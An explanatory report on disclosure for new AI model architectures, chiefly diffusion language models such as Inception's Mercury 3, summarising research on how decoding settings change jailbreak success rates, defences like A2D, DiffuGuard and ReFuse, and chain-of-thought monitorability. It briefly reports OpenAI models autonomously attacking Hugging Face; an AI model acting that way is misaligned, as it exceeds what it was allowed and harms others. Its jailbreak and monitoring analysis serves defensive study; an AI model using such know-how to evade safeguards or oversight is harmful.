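# What Startups Should Disclose When They Release New AI Model Architectures

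## What is a new model architecture, and what is there to disclose about it?

In October 2026, the startup Inception began selling a language model called Mercury 3. *Diffusion at Scale* (2026) presents the model as a replacement that fits into a customer's existing software "with no rewrites". Most language models write an answer word by word, but Mercury 3 works on many words at once. A company that wants to run its customer support on such a model has reason to ask whether the usual safety tests still apply, since researchers developed most of them on word-by-word models.

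What there is to disclose depends on what is new about the model. Sellers tend to call the new part the "architecture", a word that in commercial use covers several different things.

### Architecture, training objective and decoding process

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed plan for combining those numbers with the input. Strictly speaking, the architecture is this plan. It specifies how many layers the network has, what each layer computes and how information passes from one position in the text to another. Nearly all well-known language models use an architecture called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In its central operation, attention, the network processes each position in the text by drawing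 on other positions and weighing how much each one matters.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters by minimising or maximising a quantity called the training objective. For an autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, that quantity is the error in predicting the next token. A diffusion language model is instead trained to predict hidden tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes a procedure that picks at random what share of a text to hide, replaces roughly that share of its tokens with a blank called a mask, runs the network over the whole masked text, and scores only its predictions for the masked tokens. Because the share varies, the network is trained on text that is almost entirely masked as well as text that is almost complete.

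The decoding process is the procedure that turns the trained network's predictions into output, including its order, number of steps and settings. An autoregressive model generates text from left to right, with one pass through the network per token. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and refines many tokens in parallel over several passes, called denoising steps. Training does not determine which positions to fill first or how many to fill at each step, so someone has to choose. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the order, and describes the number of tokens per step as a setting that trades quality against speed. A seller can therefore change how a diffusion model writes without retraining it.

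Developers can vary these parts more or less independently, as several existing models show. Dream, a diffusion model with about seven billion parameters, began as Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. Dream's developers took the trained Qwen2.5 network and trained it further to fill in masks. *DiffRetriever* (2026) notes that the two models share an architecture and a starting point and differ only after the diffusion training. Google's DiffusionGemma was likewise developed from the autoregressive Gemma 4, according to Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production*. In both cases, the network remained a Transformer.

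In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) trained one Transformer on a weighted sum of the next-token and mask-filling objectives. It can decode token by token, by diffusion, or in a combined mode where diffusion drafts several tokens and the same network then checks them autoregressively. With identical weights, an eight-billion-parameter version averaged 70.6% on six coding and mathematics tests when decoding token by token and 69.8% when decoding by diffusion. In a second comparison, they kept the network, the amount of training and the token-by-token decoding fixed, and added only the mask-filling objective. The average over ten tests barely moved, from 63.2% to 63.6%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 71.7% to 68.7%. The differences are small and the tests measure usefulness, so the results establish nothing about safety. But they show that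 an average can hide a shift in one behaviour, in this case instruction following, which many safeguards rely on.

An autoregressive Transformer lets each position draw only on earlier positions, while a diffusion model lets it draw on later ones too. Engineers switch between the two by changing a filter on the attention operation, which adds no parameters. The model that Fu and colleagues built changes the filter depending on its mode. Whether changing the filter counts as changing the architecture is largely a matter of taste.

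Companies use the term "architecture" even more loosely. In its press release for an earlier model, Mercury 2, Inception called the model's diffusion-based generation an "architectural breakthrough", and The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* described the product as replacing the standard Transformer architecture with a diffusion-based approach. But diffusion is a method of training and generation, and the underlying network can still be a Transformer. A customer who reads "new architecture" in an announcement still has to find out whether the network, the training objective, the decoding method, or some combination of these has changed.

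### New to the market, old in research

A design is commercially novel if it is new to the market, even if researchers have long known about it. For example, *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) observes that the mask-filling objective is the same as that of BERT, a model for analysing text that Google released in 2018, except that the pattern of masking is more complex. BERT's developers hid a small, fixed share of the tokens, whereas diffusion training varies the share from none to all, which makes it possible to generate a text from blanks. Inception's approach also builds on published research. *Text Generation by Diffusion* points to an October 2023 paper on training a diffusion model for text, co-written by one of the company's founders.

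This narrows what a company has to explain. The research literature already covers how diffusion models work in general, but not which variant the company trained, what settings it uses to serve the model to customers, or the results of safety tests on that particular model.

### The families now on sale or close to it

Diffusion models are the most commercially visible family, and Inception is the example here. The startup compares its approach to an editor revising a whole draft at once. In practice, many diffusion models work in blocks. They finish one block of text by repeated denoising, then move to the next block on the right, so they keep a left-to-right order between blocks but not within them. The developer chooses the block size, which also limits what the model is trained on. *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (2026) points out that a model trained this way encounters only certain arrangements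 of finished and blank text, and that the training objective does not constrain its behaviour on any others.

State-space and hybrid models usually change only the network. In a Transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so computation and memory use grow as the text gets longer. A state-space layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every token. This takes less computation and memory on long documents, but the summary can lose details. Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer to get most of the saving while keeping some ability to look back at the exact text. The Israeli company AI21 Labs has offered such hybrids, under the name Jamba, since 2024. They are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict the next token and write from left to right. In the strict sense of the word, then, a hybrid has a newer architecture than a diffusion model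 that runs on a plain Transformer, although it looks conventional to a customer watching the text appear.

Another family of models reasons in internal states instead of written text. Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Pathway, which describes its work as going beyond the Transformer, wants to avoid much of that writing. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Ben Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that putting reasoning into words is not the optimal way to do it. The company's BDH-CQ model, with 150 million parameters, reasons by repeatedly updating lists of numbers that don't correspond to particular words. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring visual rules from a few examples, with two attempts allowed per puzzle and a computed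 cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Live Science, in *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* (2026), took the work as a sign that nonverbal reasoning may be the next step towards machines with human-like intelligence. The model is small, its developers have tested it on puzzles, and it is much further from everyday commercial use than the diffusion models or the hybrids.

This last family matters for safety because people read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

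The looped Transformer falls between written and unwritten reasoning. It sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that applies its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The model produces nothing readable between the two passes. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used the technique in part of its Astra model, and that several safety experts feared this would set a precedent leading to models with wholly opaque reasoning. Raschka thought the report was probably right but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. He also doubted that looping hides much, because a looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and the loops only add computation before each token.

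Raschka's argument about the mechanism is the stronger one, but it does not fully resolve the worry about how much of the work might move into the loops over time. The amount of looping is therefore more informative than whether a model loops at all. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed the amount when he said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, the company's 2023 model. The amount is also not always fixed. Raschka describes a 2025 research model in which whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops, so two customers with the same weights could be using systems that do very different amounts of work that is not written out.

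### What to disclose, to whom, and with what access

In its disclosure, a company can describe its network and state its training objective, or the sequence of objectives if it trained in stages, as Fu and colleagues did. It can give the decoding order, the number of steps and the other decoding settings, and say which of them customers can change. It can also report safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do or tends to do harmful things, or how well its safeguards hold. These results are much easier to interpret when the company also reports the decoding settings that the testers used.

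Companies usually put such information in one of two documents. A model card is a short public document describing a model, its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is generally longer and covers the product as people use it, including the safeguards around the model and the safety evaluations. Neither necessarily explains the model's design. According to Raschka, Astra's system card reported that the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The card linked this mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought, but did not establish whether looping contributed.

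Different audiences need different amounts of detail. The public, including journalists and prospective buyers, sees only what a company chooses or has to publish, and mostly needs a plain account of what the model is for and how it did in tests. A downstream developer, a company that builds a product on another company's model, needs to know more about decoding because it may change the decoding settings and must answer to its own customers for the results. It can also get details under contract that are never made public.

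Regulators can also take information in confidence, and they have to decide which models their rules cover. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many systems. Lawmakers also use training compute as a rough measure of a model's size and power. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

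Outside researchers at universities, institutes and independent testing organisations want to check a company's statements themselves. A document is rarely enough for that, so they need access to the model. With black-box access, which any paying customer has, they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights or internal states. Partial access adds some internal information or control, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different tokens, the unfinished drafts between denoising steps, or the ability to set the number of steps. With full access, they can examine the weights and internal states directly, and ideally the training code and records too.

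Some companies release open weights, model parameters that anyone can download and run, which gives everyone most of what full access offers. Anyone can count the layers of Nanbeige4.2-3B and see that it applies them twice, whereas for Astra, as Raschka remarks, outsiders have to rely on unverified reporting. But weights don't include a record of how the model was trained. Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same layers in the same arrangement, and a researcher who had only the two files would have to run experiments to work out that one of the models had learned to fill in blanks.

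## Why can a new training objective or decoding process change what safety tests show?

Dream and Qwen2.5 share a network design but differ in the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss determines which kinds of unfinished text a model learns to complete, including when a company trains it to refuse harmful requests. The loss leaves some choices to be made when the model generates text, and these can change its answers even if the weights stay the same.

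### The two loss functions

Take a text x made up of n tokens, x_1 to x_n. An autoregressive model gives the text a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign makes it a quantity to minimise:

L(x) = −Σ log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The sum runs over positions i from 1 to n. θ stands for the network's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the network assigns with those parameters. A correct token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if the network gave it 1%.

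For diffusion models, Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025), in *Mercury*, Inception's technical report on its first commercial models, give this loss:

L(x) = −E_t[γ(t) · E log p_θ(x | z_t)]

Here z_t is a damaged copy of the clean text x, and t is the level of damage, from almost none to pure noise. The term log p_θ(x | z_t) is higher when the network recovers x from z_t more accurately. The inner E averages this term over the copies that the noising procedure could produce at level t. The factor γ(t), which is zero or larger, sets how much each level counts, and E_t averages over the levels. The developer chooses γ, which Khanna and colleagues call user-specified, but they do not give the function they used.

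In most open diffusion models, the damage consists of masks, so the formula reduces to a weighted mask-filling loss (*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In the usual version, given in *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the trainer adds up the prediction errors at the masked positions and divides by the masking rate, the randomly drawn probability of masking each token. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 leaves about ten blanks that each count tenfold, and a rate of 0.5 leaves about fifty that each count double. Lightly and heavily masked copies therefore carry about the same total weight. A company that chose a different γ could train its model harder on nearly blank text, or on nearly finished text.

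Companies usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after the main training. According to Khanna and colleagues, standard alignment methods also work for Mercury, and the key change is replacing the autoregressive loss with the diffusion loss. This changes the situations in which the model learns to refuse. An autoregressive model learns to continue a reply whose beginning is complete, whereas a diffusion model learns to fill blanks anywhere in one, with text on either side.

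The losses also differ in how they treat combinations of tokens. With the autoregressive loss, the network predicts each token from all the tokens before it. With the masked diffusion loss, the network predicts each blank separately, and the loss doesn't measure whether the predictions for two blanks fit together, so whoever designs the decoding process has to account for this.

### Decoding, step by step

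A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a preset number of blanks, or masks. In each denoising step, as *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each blank. The sampler, the program that runs the decoding, then picks one candidate per blank, either the most probable token or a random draw. It ranks the candidates, usually by the network's confidence in them, and keeps the top few. It turns the rest back into masks, which researchers call remasking. The kept tokens become part of the input for the next step.

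In this standard form, a token never changes once it is kept, and only new candidates can be masked again. Other samplers can also remask kept tokens. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) presents one whose output approaches the quality of autoregressive models as the number of sampling steps increases.

The process stops when no blanks remain. A model that works in blocks repeats it for each block. In some models, the number of steps depends on the text. *How diffusion language models generate text* (onusoz, 2026) describes Google's DiffusionGemma, which starts each block of 256 positions from random tokens instead of masks. On every pass, the model keeps high-confidence proposals and replaces uncertain ones with new random tokens. It finalizes the block once the text is stable and confidence is high.

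With 256 blanks and 256 steps, the sampler fills one blank per step. With 64 steps, it fills four per step and needs a quarter as many passes through the network. Filling several blanks at once makes diffusion models fast, but it also causes a particular kind of error.

Suppose a prompt calls for the name of an American city, two blanks remain, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfectly trained network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the sampler fills both blanks in the same step, it draws the words independently, so "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" each come up a quarter of the time. Half of the outputs are mismatched, even though every probability was correct. If the sampler instead fills the first blank and runs the network again, the second prediction takes the first word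 into account. After "New", the network gives "York" a probability of nearly 100%, so one more pass removes the error. *Insertion Language Models* (Patel, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors as incoherences that come from unmasking several tokens at once.

The rule for choosing words also matters. If "New York" has a probability of 60% and "Los Angeles" 40%, drawing both words independently in a single step gives a mismatched pair, such as "New Angeles", 48% of the time. A sampler that always takes the most probable word avoids mismatches but never produces "Los Angeles". Drawing randomly in two steps, one word per step, reproduces the 60–40 split.

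The same arithmetic applies to the opening of a reply to a harmful request. Suppose the network gives refusal a 90% probability and compliance 10%. A sampler that draws one word at a time at random complies with one request in ten, while one that always takes the most probable word never complies. A sampler that draws the two opening words at once mixes refusal and compliance 18% of the time, and later steps must continue from that mixture. Real replies are longer and messier, but the number of steps and the remasking rule still change the distribution of outputs. A safety score therefore holds only for the decoding settings that the testers used.

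### How much the settings matter in practice

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the remasking rule on LLaDA, an open research model with eight billion parameters, using a public set of prompts that other researchers had written to get around safety training. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 23.95% of the prompts when the sampler kept the most confident tokens, and to 20.65% when it kept tokens at random. Switching to random selection also lowered Dream's rate from 3.30% to 2.30% on the same prompts, and from 99.23% to 79.23% on an attack designed for diffusion models. Li and colleagues think that the confidence rule discards refusal words that score only slightly lower than harmful ones. But random selection also reduced LLaDA's score on a mathematics test from 74.68% to 63.91%.

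Jeung and colleagues varied the order in which models filled in tokens. On a version of LLaDA that they had given extra safety training, one automated attack succeeded 22.5% of the time from left to right and 8.8% from right to left. On the original Dream, the same attack succeeded 19.4% of the time from left to right and 0.6% from right to left, but Dream mostly produced end-of-text tokens when decoding from right to left. A model that writes nothing passes any test of harmful output, so startups should report a usefulness score from the same settings alongside each safety score.

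For plain harmful requests without any attack, decoding order hardly matters. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared six orders on four open models and found that the average rate of harmful answers was 2% or less in every order. Block size also made little difference, but the rate rose from about 1% for replies of 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% for replies of 1,024. A company that tests only short replies and then sells the model for writing long documents could badly underestimate the risk.

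For the result on order, Mo and colleagues used a default of 256 steps for 256 tokens, or one token per step, so the two-city error could not occur. A commercial service that sells speed has good reason to fill several blanks per step, and the test gives no direct evidence about that case.

The settings may also change from one request to the next. Khanna and colleagues write that Inception's proprietary serving engine can automatically adjust the trade-off between speed and quality under production workloads, but they do not explain how. If the engine uses fewer steps when demand is high, a safety test run when demand is low could measure a somewhat different system from the one people use at busy times.

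### Why refusals may not carry over

Jeung and colleagues start from Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training in autoregressive models mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. This works reasonably well for a model that writes from left to right, because once it begins with a refusal, the rest of the reply follows from that. In a diffusion model, the sampler may fix later words of the reply before the first ones.

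To separate the effect of when a refusal appears from where it appears, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a refusal phrase at different positions in the blank reply before denoising began. They used the base version of LLaDA, which has had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 86.26% of the requests. That rate fell to 7.67% when the phrase was at the start of the reply, and to 41.85% when it was three quarters of the way through. A refusal that appears early in denoising therefore influences the text around it even when it is late in the reply, although it has the most effect at the start. In a second experiment, they fixed a single refusal word at a chosen step, provided it was already the network's top candidate at some position. This helped in the first few steps, but the benefit for the base models had mostly gone after the eighth.

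Without such help, the refusal words of safety-trained models cluster in the first 8% of the denoising steps. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal word had been the top candidate at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe replies. This suggests that many failures happen because the decoding process drops a refusal word that the network had ranked first.

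The 98% figure uses a low threshold, since a single refusal word at any of the first 16 positions, at any step, is enough to count. The word list for Dream includes "really" and "information", and the researchers filtered out common harmless words by comparing against programming tasks, which contain few such words anyway. The duration of the refusal signal is better evidence, because the same word list applies to both safe and unsafe replies. In LLaDA, the signal lasted an average of 7.4 steps in unsafe replies and 21.3 in safe ones.

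Wang and colleagues also tried locking in a refusal word once the signal had stayed strong for three steps in a row. On one standard set of harmful requests, LLaDA's rate of harmful answers fell from 28.75% to 23.25% and Dream's from 10% to 5.25%, while scores on a mathematics test almost didn't change. LLaDA's modest improvement suggests that dropped refusals explain only part of its failures.

Jeung and colleagues found something similar using a different method. They took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers, filled in the answers token by token, and compared the predictions of safety-trained LLaDA models with those of the base model at each step. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The divergence was high in the first steps and then shrank quickly, whether they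 filled in the answer from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training had changed how the models start a reply but left their later predictions close to the base model's.

A test that always starts with an empty reply checks a diffusion model where its safety training is strongest. But customers also buy these models to complete code or edit documents, and those tasks start with much of the text already in place.

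### Defences built for diffusion models

Jeung and colleagues propose A2D, a change to safety training. They masked random parts of harmful answers and trained the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text token. They also included harmless answers and refusals, on which the model learned to restore the original words. Because the masks fell anywhere and covered anything from a little to nearly all of the text, the model learned to stop at any position and at any stage.

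LLaDA's average rate of harmful answers fell from 60.2% to 6.8% across five kinds of test, ranging from plain requests to an attack designed for diffusion models. Ordinary refusal training on the harmful part of the same dataset reduced it only to 51.5%. Dream's average fell from 40.2% to 2.8%. LLaDA's general knowledge and mathematics scores dropped by less than a point, but it answered only 47.1% of long harmless prompts that look dangerous, down from 55.7%. The contrast with ordinary refusal training is the most useful result here, because it indicates that readers learn little about a diffusion model from a statement such as "we trained the model to refuse" unless the company also explains how.

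Li and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the decoding. The first part of their method, DiffuGuard, adds noise to the choice of which tokens to keep. Each candidate gets the score

(1 − α) · confidence + α · R

where R is a random number between 0 and 1, and α shrinks steadily to zero by the last step. Suppose a harmful word has a confidence of 0.9 and a refusal word 0.7. Under the usual rule the harmful word always wins. With α at 0.3, the refusal word wins about one time in seven. The randomness is greatest at the start, where it helps safety most, and gone by the end, where it would spoil the writing.

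The second part, an audit, compares the network's internal state for the full prompt with its state for the bare request inside it. If the two states differ too much, the system masks part of the first block again and bars the tokens that were there before. The audit requires picking out the bare request, which is easier in an experiment than in a live service.

On average over four models and six attacks, DiffuGuard reduced the attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The abstract reports a lower rate, 14.7%, for DiffuGuard combined with a safety reminder in the prompt. The reminder alone reduces the rate to about 33%, based on the averages Li and colleagues report for each model. So the one-sentence reminder did nearly as much on average as the new decoding method, though the two helped against different attacks and worked best together.

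Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, retested DiffuGuard on LLaDA with nine kinds of harmful request and attack. DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 63.29% to 46.09%, while the safety reminder alone lowered it to 28.41%. Li and colleagues used a different mix of attacks, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other, but they show how much a defence's apparent effectiveness can depend on the choice of attacks.

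Hazimeh and colleagues' own method, ReFuse, decides whether to refuse a request before the model writes anything. A diffusion model computes internal states for the blank positions of a reply as soon as it receives the prompt, which an ordinary autoregressive model does not do. ReFuse uses two simple classifiers, one for the states at the prompt and one for the states at the blanks. It takes a weighted average of their scores and refuses the request if the average passes a threshold. The researchers trained each classifier on 2,048 examples.

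On LLaDA, the average attack success rate fell from 63.29% to 3.31%. With the prompt classifier alone, it was 11.27%, so the blanks contain information that is harder to extract from the prompt states. On Dream, the average with the full method was still 13.23%, and one type of attack succeeded 87% of the time. The method made LLaDA only slightly less useful. The model refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, and refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 12.22% to 15.56%. An attacker allowed to see the detector's score and try again succeeded on 11% of the harmful goals within nine rounds.

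ReFuse acts before decoding, so its results depend less on the decoding settings. Detection stayed effective when Hazimeh and colleagues varied the reply length and the remasking rule without retraining the classifiers. This is an advantage over a defence inside the decoding process for a company that adjusts its decoding when demand is high. But only someone with access to the model's internal states can run or check such a detector.

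### Resistance to older attacks

Some evidence favours diffusion models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that works well on autoregressive models succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. It cites a rate of about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B, but that figure comes from another paper, and the two models differ in much more than how they generate text. In a separate comparison on a common set of harmful requests, several attacks that need only ordinary access to a model were also less effective against diffusion models than against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

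He and colleagues suggest that repeated denoising filters out unsafe text. They assume that each step reduces the probability of an unsafe result by some fraction. If every step removed a tenth of the remaining probability, twenty steps would reduce it to 12% of its starting value. In their experiments, compliant phrases appeared in early steps and gave way to refusals later. They judged safety at each step by looking for typical refusal phrases, which is a rough measure.

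This is consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that early tokens decide the outcome, although the two seem to conflict. Later steps can correct a candidate token because the sampler can still discard it, but a kept token influences everything that follows. The amount of correction therefore depends on how many tokens the sampler keeps at each step. If a company speeds up its model by keeping more tokens per step, there are fewer steps in which to correct candidates, so the extra safety that He and colleagues describe may shrink. The experiments described here did not test this directly.

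However, He et al. found a type of attack that the filtering does not stop, and it succeeded against Gemini Diffusion, a proprietary Google model. A company that reports good results only on attacks designed for autoregressive models has shown that its model resists those attacks, but it has not tested the model against the attacks most likely to succeed.

Another objection is that design gets too much attention. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that tendencies to refuse or comply stay stable within a model family across sizes and generations. They conclude that the objectives of later training shape safety behaviour more than architecture does. The diffusion results partly support this. On the prompts that Li and colleagues used, LLaDA gave harmful answers about seven times as often as Dream under the same remasking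 rule, while changing the rule moved LLaDA's rate by only three points. Knowing how a company trained its model for safety is therefore probably more useful than knowing the remasking rule. But the loss is part of that training, and ordinary refusal training failed on LLaDA, which shows that a training recipe can be much less effective on a different kind of model.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

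Models that reason in internal states raise concerns more about oversight than about refusals. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain why written reasoning is useful for safety. A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before producing a token. On a hard task that needs many steps in sequence, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as working memory. A person or a second model can read these notes for signs of an intention to misbehave. The researchers called this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it through training that puts pressure on the notes or through designs that reason without words. They urged developers to measure how monitorable their models are and to consider this when choosing an architecture.

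Written reasoning was never a complete record, because a model can leave out what influenced its answer and need not write anything down on easy tasks. But it gives a partial guarantee that hard thinking leaves a readable trace, and internal reasoning removes that guarantee. The size of the loss depends on how much computation the model can do between two written tokens. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs the same layers twice, which doubles that amount, but the guarantee mostly holds, whereas a model like BDH-CQ writes down none of its reasoning.

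Diffusion models can write out a chain of thought, which Khanna and colleagues list among Mercury's abilities, but that text may not show how the model reached its answer. Hazimeh and colleagues point to earlier findings that diffusion models often settle on an answer well before denoising ends. If the sampler fixes the answer first and fills in the reasoning afterwards, the reasoning may read well but have played little part in producing the answer. A reader could not tell this from the finished text, but a record of the order in which the sampler fixed the tokens would help.

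Monitors that use a model's internal states might replace some of what is lost. In *D^2-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise harmful prompts from a diffusion model's states during denoising. On most of the models they tested, using all the steps worked better than using only the last one. The classifier made many more mistakes when it was close to undecided at a large number of steps, so they passed those cases to a larger classifier. The whole monitor has fewer than a million parameters, small enough to run on every request.

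This is encouraging, but recognising harmful requests is easier than the task people read chains of thought for. A classifier can learn to recognise harmful requests because researchers have thousands of labelled examples, but nobody has a comparable collection of examples of models secretly planning something. Investigators read the reasoning of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face to find out what had happened, which a classifier that gives one number per request would not have shown them.

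### Hybrids, and the limits of research models

Published safety evidence on state-space and hybrid models appears to be much thinner than the evidence on diffusion models, but their design gives some indication of the risks. AI21's Jamba models produce the words of a reply in order, from first to last, so existing refusal tests should apply to them more easily than to diffusion models. Memory is the main concern, because a state-space layer's running summary could lose a safety instruction given at the start of a very long conversation. Tests with short prompts would not reveal this. Experiments are needed to determine whether it happens in practice and whether the remaining attention layers prevent it.

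Even for diffusion models, most of the experiments used LLaDA, its variants and Dream, which have about seven or eight billion parameters. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to newer and more complex designs. The developers of these open models have not published their full safety training, so Jeung and colleagues had to add A2D after that training and could not test it as part of the original process. Google released the weights of DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, but no white paper. For *DiffusionGemma Explained*, Gao had to work out parts of its design from the weights and a code notebook.

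The attack on Gemini Diffusion is the main exception, and it shows that at least one weakness of the open models extends to a commercial one. It does not provide a success rate for Mercury or any other product. Results from open models may not predict those rates well, because a commercial service may have filters that the research versions lack and may run far fewer denoising steps than the researchers did.

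## What do startups with new architectures disclose now?

A customer who wants to know how Mercury behaves has to start with Inception's own documents, which have become less technical as the models have grown. Inception published a technical report on its first models in 2025. Its launch posts for the three larger models released since cover speed, price and usefulness, but their text contains no safety results.

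### The first Mercury models

Inception launched Mercury Coder, a pair of models for writing code, in February 2025. *Text Generation by Diffusion* noted at the time that the company had shared little about parameter counts, training data or training methods. Khanna and colleagues filled some of these gaps in June. They confirmed that the network is a Transformer and gave the general form of the diffusion loss, but not the weighting function Inception chose.

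Khanna and colleagues are vaguer about the data. Inception trained the models on "the order of trillions of tokens" from web crawls and from curated real and synthetic datasets. The paper does not give the share of each or the date of the newest material, and it describes no filtering for dangerous content. It also gives no parameter count for Mini or Small.

Without these numbers, an outsider cannot estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb for Transformers puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The company's description fits both two trillion and nine trillion tokens. If Mini had ten billion parameters, which is only a guess for illustration, two trillion tokens would imply about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and nine trillion would imply about 5.4 × 10^23.

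Khanna and colleagues don't disclose the number of denoising steps used in decoding or the rule for choosing which tokens to keep. Those details are part of Inception's proprietary serving engine.

Khanna and colleagues give safety training one short paragraph. They name two standard methods for training a model on people's preferences between answers, and write that Mercury models "can benefit from" them to improve performance. They do not say whether Inception used either method on Mercury Coder, or what it trained the models to refuse.

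All the results concern coding and speed, but some come from outsiders. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the speeds and two of the coding scores. On Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions from different models, Mini tied for second place. Khanna and colleagues also print the full tables, so readers can catch mistakes. For example, Mini's average delay on Copilot Arena is 25 milliseconds in the text but 0.25 seconds, ten times as long, in the table. The table is probably right, because the text also describes Mini as about four times faster than GPT-4o Mini, which took 0.84 seconds.

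### Three larger models, with less detail

Stefano Ermon, Inception's chief executive, who co-wrote the technical report, announced in *The Next Step for dLLMs* that the company had raised $50 million from investors.

Mercury 2 followed in February 2026. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon says the model refines many tokens in parallel over "a small number of steps", but he doesn't give the number. He also says customers can adjust how much the model reasons. Inception's press release lists scores for mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and tool use. The instruction-following score of 71.3 is the closest to a safety result, but a model that follows harmless instructions well may also follow harmful ones.

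Inception released its next model, Mercury 2.5, on 8 September 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Ermon reports a "40% increase in intelligence" over Mercury 2. He also gives a rare detail about training, saying that Inception used customer feedback and failures in live products to improve its tests and decide what to train on. This could improve safety if the failures included harmful answers or successful attacks, but Ermon does not say what kinds of failure the company collected, and the post's examples are about speed and cost.

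Inception released Mercury 3 six weeks later. It describes the model as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1 and three times as intelligent across standard benchmarks. The company concludes that the scaling laws behind autoregressive models also hold for diffusion. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Inception's post charts intelligence against model size, but the text gives no formula and no figures for data or compute, so other researchers cannot check the conclusion.

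The post also quotes customers who ran their own tests. Shuhao Zhang of TinyFish, which builds software agents that use websites, tried Mercury 3 on 50 navigation tasks and found that it completed half of them, "significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol". Zhang does not give GPT-6.1-Sol's score. With only 50 tasks, chance could move a result of 50% by about 14 points in either direction. The test also measured only whether the agent finished its task, not how it responds to hidden instructions that an attacker has placed in a web page. Such instructions are a well-known danger for browsing agents, the first use that Inception describes in its post.

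Another customer, Michael Tong, whose company makes a study tool called RevisionDojo, calls Mercury 3 a "drop-in swap" for the models the company used before. That convenience makes disclosure more important. A developer that tested its old model with students' questions could replace it in an afternoon, but the results would not apply to the new model.

### How large is Mercury 3?

Inception has not published a parameter count for Mercury 3. In *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, Hiner (2026) suspects that the number is fairly small and that the company does not want people to underestimate the model.

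Inception's other statements put a rough lower limit on the size. In September, Inception said Mercury 2.5 was, to its knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. If Inception knew of Google's 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma, released in June, and counted parameters the same way, Mercury 2.5 has more than 26 billion. Mercury 3 should be even larger, because the September post described the model then in training as the company's largest yet. Hiner could still be right, because a model several times the size of DiffusionGemma would be far below the trillion parameters he gives for frontier models.

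The comparison with Mercury 1 is harder to interpret. Inception says that the 40-fold increase is in "total parameters" and that the new model is just as fast as the old one. A mixture of experts could explain this, because such a network is divided into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Newer chips could also explain some of the speed. Inception ran the first Mercury on Nvidia's H100 chips and Mercury 2 on the later Blackwell generation, but for Mercury 3 it mentions only "NVIDIA GPUs".

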